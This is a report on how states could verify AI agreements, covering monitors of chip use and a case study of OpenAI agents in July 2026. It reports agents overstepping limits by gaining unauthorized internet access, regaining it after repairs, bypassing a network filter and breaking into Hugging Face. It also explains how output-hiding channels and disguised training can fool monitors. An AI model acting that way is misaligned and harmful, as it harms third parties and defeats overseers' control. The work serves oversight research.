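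Hidden messages in a model's answers are harder to remove. Computers round numbers in slightly different ways, so a rerun has to tolerate small differences, and B could choose answers within that tolerance to carry a message. *Fingerprinting* estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This leak would almost disappear if the same calculation always gave exactly the same result, which existing software can already ensure on fixed hardware.

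The device is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packets at the higher speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. A more serious limitation is that the device checks only data that crosses the boundary, so it makes the results of secret work hard to take out but can't show that no such work took place.

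Confidential computing is therefore more practical for chip sales in the near future, at least between states that trust the manufacturer. Rivals have more reason to wait for network devices. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could eventually use both in parallel, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle be enough on its own to verify compliance if states implemented it fully.

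| Layer | What it contributes | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Exists in part, but not proven against a determined state |
| Network taps | Copies of, or commitments to, data moving between machines | Proposal that uses existing parts |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of work, such as power use | Laboratory prototypes on single chips |
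| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Could start now |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the other side did not choose to provide | Exists |

In the first layer, confidential computing is on the market, but meters inside the chip that count its calculations are not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that such mechanisms are at "low technological readiness" and have no functional prototypes.

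The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. A whistleblower program has many chances to expose a forbidden project with 300 employees, but hardly any if the project has only three loyal engineers.

The technical layers may be less independent than they look. Network taps and analog sensors both need a small cluster of trusted computers to analyze their data. If B compromises that cluster, it can defeat both layers at once.

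Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how a state could show that known chips are not being used for a large training run. They thought the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, but that giving inspectors more access could often make up for missing technology.

One of the more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the group needs to send only about one megabyte a second to answer its users. To join a larger training run for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, the same group would have to send 200 gigabytes to share one full set of updates. At one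 megabyte a second, that would take more than two days.

Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any of B's code, and Scher and Thiergart expected it to require only minor changes to existing technology. But developers are learning to train with smaller and less frequent exchanges of data. If Harack and colleagues are right to assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, a limit that works today may later fail to prevent training. The limit also doesn't stop B from training a small model on the 128 chips alone.

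Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor placed beside each AI chip, inside a case that can detect tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Owners could add one version to existing chips, but this too was a proposal when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

### Rerunning declared work

Rerunning a computation in the neutral data center is useful only if an honestly reported computation gives nearly the same result twice. Language models often give different results for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different outputs. The outputs varied because of small rounding differences, which depend on the chip, the software and the other requests the computer is handling at the same time.

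Karvonen and colleagues dealt with deliberate randomness by giving the provider and the verifier the same starting number for their random choices. Over 98 percent of the tokens then matched exactly. When tokens differed, the test measured how much higher the verifier's copy of the model scored its own token than the provider's. Rounding errors produce small differences in score, while a different model or setting tends to produce larger ones.

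The method used no more than 300 tokens of output to detect a model whose owner had compressed its weights to four bits each. It scored above 0.999 at telling compressed models from unaltered ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The provider does no extra computing. The verifier has to rerun the model, but it can process a finished answer all at once, often three to five times as fast as the provider generated it.

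When honest providers used different types of chip, the method had more trouble with a slight change in how randomly one model chose its words. States could reduce this problem by recording which chip and software produced each answer.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the rerun. It proves mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about the data. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to make the proof for each step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and 19 for the proof.

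Training is harder to rerun because it takes so long and usually begins with random weights. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs of the same procedure can produce different, equally valid models, so A can't repeat the whole run and compare the results. But A can replay a few steps if B has committed to the weights at the start of those steps and the data used in them. The result should match B's apart from rounding errors.

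In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that replays a random sample of about 1 percent of training steps. It also records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, so that a trainer can't easily alter the model between checks. The chance of replaying at least one false step follows the same formula as the chance of noticing a missing chip. It is about 95 percent if the trainer falsifies 300 steps, but about 10 percent if the trainer falsifies ten. In experiments, Liu and Sharma detected data substitutions with near certainty when the trainer replaced enough data to meaningfully influence the model's behavior.

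In a test on a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. With a 19% increase, a 30-day run would take nearly 36 days. The tests covered models with 100 million to two billion weights, but some commercial models have hundreds of times as many.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to make machine learning research more trustworthy, and their practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify a protected program on its own computers. A government that distrusts another would probably not accept that assumption. In the Oxford scheme, inspected hardware would have to do that program's job. Even then, a successful replay would confirm only the training run B declared, and B could have done another on the same chips.

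### Reading the power supply

A chip can't calculate without drawing current, so measuring that current is one way to look for undeclared work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes such measurements on one Nvidia H200. A program used them to distinguish training a model from running one and from other computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training was especially easy to recognize when the chip updated the model's weights.

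*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead used measurements that chips already report about themselves, so the monitoring does not slow them down. This method needs no probe, but an operator can falsify the reports.

Both methods did worse against some operators who tried to hide their training. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the method based on chips' own reports was 98 percent accurate overall but caught only 43 percent of one disguised form of training. In the study with the probe, detection of a similar disguise fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test that looked for weight updates raised it to at least 98 percent.

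Kimpson trained a monitor only on permitted work, rather than on forbidden work, and it raised an alarm when the current looked different. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and tried five ways of disguising training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

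The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is tolerable for one chip, but at the same rate A would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day from 10,000 chips. The real number could be much lower or higher, because one false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate. A could have the neutral data center automatically check the records behind each alarm and send inspectors only when the records fail that check.

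The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which made the mistake obvious. Adding training to the recording was more dangerous. The monitor had set its alarm threshold using 340 five-second stretches of permitted work. Adding 18 stretches of training, or 90 seconds, raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. A should therefore choose and supervise the work on the chips during the recording.

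The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and the operator did not adjust its disguises to fool the monitor, whereas a government would. Detailed power measurements can also reveal private data, so B may insist that the measurements go only to the neutral data center.

### Accounting for every chip-day

Reruns and sensors are more useful when A combines them in compute accounting. A compares the work B's chips could have done with the work B has declared and A has checked. The difference is the most work B could have hidden on those chips.

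For example, 10,000 chips have 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If verified work explains 92 percent of them, 24,000 chip-days are missing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing time allows

24,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations.

That is about 4 percent of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. B could not have hidden a training run the size of GPT-4's in one month, but it could have trained a much smaller model or improved an existing one.

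In a larger fleet of a million chips, a gap of 8 percent would allow about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a month, enough to train GPT-4 four times. To limit the unexplained operations to the number in the first example, verified work would have to account for 99.92 percent of the chip-days. Better algorithms make the problem worse because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model.

B may have innocent reasons for the gap. Chips break, wait for data or stand idle at night, and a power sensor could confirm some of this. But B could also hide work inside the declared 92 percent by exaggerating how long its jobs took. If an honest operator could have done the declared work in 10 percent less time, B gained another 27,600 chip-days, more than the visible gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists estimating how efficiently a given job could run on given hardware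 as an open research problem.

### Hidden sites and scattered training

Compute accounting doesn't cover chips that A doesn't know exist. A hidden site with 10,000 chips of the same speed could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, half the GPT-4 estimate, while the declared sites passed every test. *Fingerprinting* doesn't address hidden sites, and the neutral data center can't check them because they never send it a commitment.

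Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. Tracking should work well for new chips but less well for those that have already disappeared, such as chips smuggled into China. Harack and colleagues add that records of electricity infrastructure can reveal an undeclared data center, although B may consider a detailed map of its power grid a military secret.

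Known sites are also harder to check if developers can spread one training run over many of them. Suppose B has 25 data centers like the one in the accounting example, each with 8 percent of its chip-days unexplained. Together, these gaps allow about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4, even though each gap looks harmless by itself. A therefore has to add up the gaps across all sites and look for traffic between them.

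A verifying state must also decide which sites are too small to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which spares universities and small companies a lot of intrusion. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so even fairly small data centers might need monitoring.

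Armies may refuse to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting those chips in data centers built in shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal a container, and B would then move it to a secret location while it continued to send evidence of its work. If contact stopped, B would have to bring it back for inspection. Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative. Sensor readings might reveal the location, and B might have to return the container to the inspectors if a chip broke.

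B could also benefit militarily without misusing any transferred chip. If B already uses 10,000 of its own chips for its hospitals, it could move that work onto A's chips and give its own to the army. A's chips would run only permitted models, so they would pass every check of commitments, reruns and power readings. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to cover B's other chips. That would amount to regulating B's data centers, which Harack and colleagues judged unverifiable in 2025.

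## Can states verify that an AI emergency is detected and reported?

A state verifying rules for data centers has to find out what another state's computers did. To verify preparation for emergencies, it also has to find out how soon the other state would notice that something had gone wrong, and whether it would tell anyone. Alerts and responses both depend on detecting the emergency first.

AI could contribute to an emergency in any field, so Harack and colleagues consider only the part that happens on computers. They rated this part unverifiable in 2025. An incident in July 2026 showed that detection can be slow even within a single company.

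### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, on computers that should have had no open connection to the internet. No human told the agents to attack another company. The dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published in August and from its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

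| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team saw signs of it around the same time. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led OpenAI to open a security incident and repair the affected system. |
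| 8 July | Agents regained internet access, a day after the tests had resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly. |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

Eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI then took one day to tell Hugging Face and one more to tell the public. Most of the delay therefore came from detection, and a stricter reporting duty would have saved two days at most. The delay also harmed OpenAI, because its agents were gradually gaining access to the company's own research systems from 13 to 19 July.

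Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's accidental attack, noticed it before OpenAI did. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most instructive is the alert of 27 June, which probably seemed harmless because a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking. The observations from late May also failed to reach the right people, and the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how significant the agents' behavior was. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered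 a faster response.

Outsiders have to take much of this chronology on trust. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident, but only from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. A rival government would probably still ask for the original logs.

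### What a detector has to see

The checks on transferred chips would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI. The chips were presumably in the right building, running a test that the company had scheduled. Compute accounting would have left no unexplained chip-days, and a power sensor would have recorded the power use of an ordinary model. The danger came from what the agents did with their access, which a detector can notice only by examining what models write, which commands they run and which other computers they contact. Harack and colleagues therefore say that detection systems need extensive access to the computations taking place.

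An audit after the fact can use the same information, but it usually comes too late. Suppose inspectors read a data center's complete records on one fixed day each month. The July episode lasted about five days, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the end of the break-in on 13 July, so the chance of an audit falling during it is about one in six. Otherwise the inspectors would read about the break-in after it was over. To warn Hugging Face before 11 July, they would have had to check at least every three days and understand the records at once. Even daily checks might have been too slow, because the agents found the credentials they needed on 10 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems the next day.

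Near-live access to records makes the transparency-security tradeoff worse. Records that reveal a runaway agent also reveal a company's research, and perhaps an army's plans. A state could avoid sharing the records by running the detector inside the data center and sending out only an alarm. Both states could read the detector's code in advance, but the verifying state would also need to know that the detector receives all the records and that nobody has switched it off.

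OpenAI's test is an example of the second problem. The company says the safeguards in its public products would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe. It had left them out of the test to measure the models' full capabilities. An inspector who examined only the public products would have found working safeguards and missed the research systems where the unsafe behavior started.

Harack and colleagues ask how much a verifier should worry about the remaining 20 percent of a state's chips if a perfect system covers the other 80 percent. For emergencies, that depends on what the uncovered chips run. An experimental model with reduced safeguards on 2 percent of the chips may well be more dangerous than all the customer service models running on the rest.

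Some alarms will need human judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest that when an automated test finds a problem, human assessors could study the data inside a neutral data center and send out only a single yes or no. The assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues mention banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live at an isolated site for years.

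Harack and colleagues also consider disconnecting the neutral data center from all networks, but only where verification doesn't need to be quick. An emergency detector must work quickly, so it can't use that protection and is more exposed to spying than the slower checks on what chips are used for. The assessors would also have to be in the building already when the alarm came.

### What counts as an emergency?

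Detecting an AI emergency requires knowing what counts as one, and governments have not agreed on a definition. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement that followed mentions only "AI incidents". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether this phrase means a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

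The definition decides how early a warning has to come. Applied to OpenAI's agents, four possible triggers give very different dates.

| Possible trigger | When OpenAI's agents first met it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains internet access that its operator did not allow | By 26 May | Probably common and mostly harmless |
| Agents take control of one of their operator's own systems | 26 June | Affects one company, which may want to keep it private |
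| Agents break into another organization's systems | 9 July, or 13 May if using somebody else's credentials counts | The harm has already begun |
| The incident threatens national security | Unclear | Each government decides for itself |

The break-in on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, was into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service.

The first three triggers are clearly easier to verify than a threat to national security. Engineers can check a log to see whether an agent reached the internet or took over a server, and two who read the same log will usually agree. Whether an incident threatened national security is a matter of judgment, so a government that didn't report one can always claim that it judged the incident to be minor, and inspectors could not prove otherwise.

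A definition based on damage would be easy to apply but would exclude most near misses. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or product availability. Yet the company calls it a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Other governments might have learned more from this near miss than from a larger accident with an ordinary cause.

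Examples may work better than a general definition of an emergency. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors start, escalate or prolong a war. Two governments could list such cases and decide whether each requires a call. This would take few resources and reveal few secrets, although the first real emergency might not resemble anything on the list.

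### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a state monitors a million computing jobs, one of which is a real emergency. If its detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless jobs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the detector also catches the real emergency, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine.

More generally, let π be the share of jobs that are emergencies, s the share of emergencies that the detector catches and f the share of harmless jobs that it flags. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

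sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

Because π is tiny, f matters much more than s. Raising s from 90 to 99 percent hardly changes the result. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.001 percent reduces the false alarms from 1,000 to 10, so about one alarm in 11 is genuine.

Whether a state can cope with 1,000 false alarms depends on how quickly they arrive. Suppose each alarm takes an hour to investigate and staff work eight hours a day. If a million jobs are spread over a month, there are about 33 alarms a day, which five people can handle. If the million jobs run in one day, 25 people need five days to clear the alarms, and they would reach the real emergency after two and a half days on average. OpenAI's agents needed only three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems.

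A second test can reduce the number of false alarms to investigate. If it also flags 0.1 percent of harmless jobs, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms remains. A remaining alarm then has roughly an even chance of being genuine. But the two tests would probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, an authorized hacking test looks like an attack whether the detector monitors the agents' commands or the network. If the second test also flags a tenth of the false alarms, 100 remain.

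The state could also make the detector less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false alarms to 100 but catches only 60 percent of emergencies. The state that runs the detector has to deal with every false alarm, whereas other countries may suffer much of the damage from an emergency it misses. The state therefore has a reason to choose the stricter setting even when its neighbors would prefer the more sensitive one. An agreement would have to specify the setting, and verifiers would have to check that nobody changed it.

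The states must then decide which alarms to pass on. If state A forwards every alarm, state B receives 1,000 useless messages for each useful one, and each message may reveal something about A's research. B will soon stop reading them. If A forwards only the alarms it has confirmed, B receives a manageable number, but later, and A decides what to leave out. B could verify fairly easily that A forwards everything, because an automatic system needs no judgment. Verifying that A uses its judgment honestly is much harder, since the events of 27 June show that competent people can investigate a real warning and still let the activity continue.

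### When does the clock start?

Governments can set deadlines for reporting, but a deadline has to count from some event. Suppose a rule gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a serious AI incident. OpenAI might have become aware on any of several dates:

- If awareness began on 26 May, when agents had unauthorized internet access and a team had seen signs of it, the report was due on 29 May.
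- If it began with the alert of 27 June, the report was due on 30 June.
- If it began when OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the report was due on 8 July.
- If it began with the alert of 19 July, the report was due on 22 July.

OpenAI's public disclosure came one day before the deadline by the last reading, and two to eight weeks after it by the others. A report on 8 July would have arrived on the day the agents regained internet access, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

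When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. A 15-day deadline counted from 26 May would have required a report by 10 June, a month before the break-in, while a 24-hour deadline counted from 19 July would have produced one a week after the break-in had ended. Lawmakers who want early warnings should consider what triggers the deadline at least as carefully as its length. But an early trigger would catch many harmless events too, so the authority that receives the reports would also have to deal with false alarms.

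A verifier would also have to establish when the company knew. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents' behavior in May, but the leaders who responded in July did not grasp its importance. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a company can postpone its reporting deadline by keeping its teams from sharing information. A deadline counted from the first relevant entry in a security log would be harder to manipulate. Sending a regulator a cryptographic commitment to each day's log would guard against rewriting, but would not help if nobody had recorded the warning.

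An agreement between states adds another delay, because the company has to tell its own government before that government can tell another. A state that promises notice within 24 hours of learning about an emergency could keep that promise even if the company had known for much longer. To promise more, the state needs authority over its companies and some way to inspect their logs.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

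After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 26 September 2026 that they would create a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

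The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA relayed a Reuters report that the two sides still communicated mainly through direct contact between senior officials. Reuters' sources said the channel was meant to keep AI incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises. Calls between senior officials could do this if the right people happen to know and trust each other. But they work less well at night or after staff changes, and a caller may not know which technical expert to ask for.

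The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November did not visibly settle these matters. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. This is weaker than the Chinese foreign ministry's statement in September that the leaders had agreed to "establish" a channel. The difference may only reflect a journalist's caution, but a verifier could do little with either version because neither specifies who must report what, or by when.

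The other commitments from Shenzhen are no easier to check. Asked about the guardrails, Trump told NBC that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Even a log showing that an officer approved every strike would not prove that the officer had assessed each one.

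Trump and Xi should have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, where they expect to meet again, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Straits Times that a key measure of success was whether the two governments could turn their leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements. For the incident channel, that would mean at least a list of reportable events, a staffed office at each end and regular test messages, all of which the two governments could set up without inspecting each other's computers.

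### Can the receiver check a notice?

Suppose AI agents from a company in state A break into a hospital network in state B, and A's government tells B when the attack began, which systems the agents reached and what A has done to stop them. B can compare these details with the hospital's records. If they match, A evidently knows what happened.

B will also want to know whether the attack was an accident, which the hospital's records can't show. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* passage quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A government that had ordered the attack would know the same details as one that had discovered an accident, so an accurate notice can't show whether the attack was deliberate.

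A again has to prove a negative, this time that nobody ordered the attack. It could show B the agents' original instructions and a record of their actions. These would be convincing only if A's company had committed to them before the attack, since otherwise A could write innocent instructions afterwards. OpenAI reconstructed its agents' actions, messages and written reasoning as far back as May, so a company with good records may have plenty of evidence. But a government that wanted to disguise an attack could also prepare innocent instructions in advance and start a "test" whose outcome it could guess.

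B might learn more from what A does. Suppose B initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent. It thinks A would send a prompt and accurate notice in 80 percent of accidents but after only 20 percent of deliberate attacks. The notice then lowers B's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 6 percent.

If deliberate attackers learned to send notices just as often, the estimate would stay at 20 percent. B should therefore give most weight to steps that an attacker would not want to take, such as telling the hospital which accounts the agents are using so that it can lock them out. OpenAI took such a step when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

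An early notice will usually be incomplete. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement two days after the 19 July alert and added updates on 29 July and 26 August as it learned more. If a treaty punished every error in a first notice, governments would wait until they were sure. A better treaty would require a short early notice, allow corrections, and judge completeness only after a fixed period.

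### Can the receiver check silence?

If a state sends no notice, there may have been no incident, or the state may have missed one or decided not to report it. Other states would see the same silence in each case. OpenAI told Hugging Face nothing between 11 and 19 July because it did not know what its agents had done, but a suspicious government might easily have mistaken those eight days of silence for concealment.

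Harack and colleagues warn that states can't be expected to report even very important events reliably, and cite the Soviet Union's attempt to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret. A meltdown releases radioactive material that other countries can measure on their own territory, but an AI incident leaves its traces mainly on the developer's computers and, if there is an attack, on the victim's.

B can therefore best tell whether A has failed to report an incident when the victim is in B. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI had noticed it, and a hospital or power company might do the same. If B could trace the attack to A, it would then know that A had missed or hidden an incident. Tracing an attack can take time. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July but learned only on 21 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

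Incidents without a foreign victim are much harder to check. Before July, OpenAI's agents had gained forbidden internet access and taken control of an internal system. Other governments would have had good reason to want to know about these incidents, since their own companies may be building similar agents, but most of the evidence was inside OpenAI. The company published the full chronology three months after the first unauthorized access, and it could presumably have kept some of it private.

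If state A reports no incidents, how much that reassures state B depends on how reliably A detects and reports them. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a serious incident in A each month. If A would detect and report 60 percent of such incidents, a month without a report lowers B's estimate that one occurred to about 2 percent. If A would report only 10 percent, the estimate falls to about 4.5 percent. B therefore needs evidence of A's reliability other than the absence of reports.

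To test detection and reporting, the two states could agree on harmless jobs that ought to trigger an alarm and run them as drills on A's computers, without telling the staff who watch for alarms. If 27 of 30 drills led to a correct notice, the true rate for such cases would probably lie between 73 and 98 percent. A drill tests the entire chain, from the detector through the company and A's government to the office in B. Drills reveal little about A's real work, but they would show B how fast A's alarms travel, which might interest a military planner.

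Drills can't show that A's government would pass on bad news it would rather hide. B could ask A for a signed message each month stating that it knows of no reportable incident. A could lie in this message as easily as it could stay silent. But if evidence of an incident turned up later, A could no longer claim that it hadn't thought the incident worth mentioning, and a commitment to the company's security logs could help show who knew about it when the message was signed.

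Drill results would also go out of date. When OpenAI repaired its systems after 5 July, it removed the means its agents had been using to exchange messages, but by 8 July they had found another. OpenAI has since used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve its monitoring. A detector trained in this way should do well in drills that repeat the July incident, but its score would be much weaker evidence that it could detect agents trying something new.

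## Can states verify an emergency response?

If state A tells state B that it has found a dangerous AI system, B will want proof that A has stopped it. A might stop a training run, withdraw a model from use, isolate a data center from outside networks or disable chips. In each case, A has to show that it acted and hasn't since reversed the action.

| Response | Evidence that A did it | Evidence that it lasts | What B could miss |
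|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Power readings and network traffic show no more updates to the weights | A verified account of what the chips do instead | A copy of the half-trained model in another building |
| Withdraw a model | B's own requests to the public service fail | Checks on what runs in A's declared data centers | Use inside the company, and copied weights |
| Isolate a data center | Inspectors see the unplugged cables | Seals, cameras and searches for wireless links | Anything that left before the isolation |
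| Disable chips | The chips draw no power | Seals, surprise visits or a lock inside the chip | Chips that A never declared |

Isolation is probably the easiest of these to witness, because inspectors can see an unplugged cable and seal the socket. But it also cuts the lines that would carry power readings and cryptographic commitments to B. To keep B informed, A could keep inspectors on site or leave one very slow line open. At 100 bytes a second, the line could carry about three commitments a second, while copying out a two-terabyte model would take more than 600 years. A short message could still reach an outside computer, so the two states would have to control which equipment can send data over the line.

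A stopped training run is easy to restart elsewhere. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second cable can carry in under three minutes. Even if resuming requires several times as much data, A could stop the run in front of the inspectors and continue it in another building the same afternoon.

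B can check that a public model has been withdrawn by sending it a request and getting no answer, but this doesn't show whether the model is still being used internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so withdrawing the public version of the model would not have stopped them.

Power measurements can't distinguish a disabled chip from an empty slot, because neither draws power. Harack and colleagues consider enclosing dozens to hundreds of chips in a "pod", whose hardware might be able to prove that a dead chip inside it is off. An emergency shutdown could use the same feature for every chip in the pod. They also mention hardware that disables itself when removed from its expected configuration, which would make it harder for A to move "disabled" chips to another site and switch them on.

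### Copied weights

To show that a model is gone, A would have to prove that no copy of its weights remains anywhere, which again means proving a negative. Even the deletion of known copies is hard to verify. If A stored the model in 20 places and inspectors are 99 percent sure of each deletion, independently of the others, they can be only 82 percent sure that all 20 copies are gone.

B could instead verify that A has no free chips on which to run the model. This works better for detecting training than use, because a large training run takes thousands of chips, while 15 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each can hold the two-terabyte model. In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 chips, 8 percent of the computing time remained unexplained. That is equivalent to 800 chips, enough to run about 50 copies of the model. B might therefore accept A's claim that it has stopped a huge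 training run but still have little reason to believe that nobody is using the model.

A can't withdraw the model if A's company has published the weights or if the model has copied itself to computers that A doesn't control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". When it is impossible, the framework calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what the AI can attack. Since there would be no halt to verify, a verifier would have to check A's defenses, for instance whether power companies had repaired known security flaws.

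### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work after its agents escaped their restrictions. No treaty required it to prove anything, but its announcements are a useful test case for how much an outsider can confirm when a developer says it has stopped.

The first response began on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the large run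 restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

OpenAI later wrote that its two-week pause in AI training "did not halt all research", although the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) could be read to mean that all training had stopped. A partial pause is harder to verify than a complete one, since the chips can switch to other work and the building's power use may hardly change. OpenAI also gave no start or end dates and announced the pause only after it had ended, so outsiders could not check it while it lasted.

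The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filter. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more security testing. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser condition, that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In both versions, OpenAI would decide when it had met the condition.

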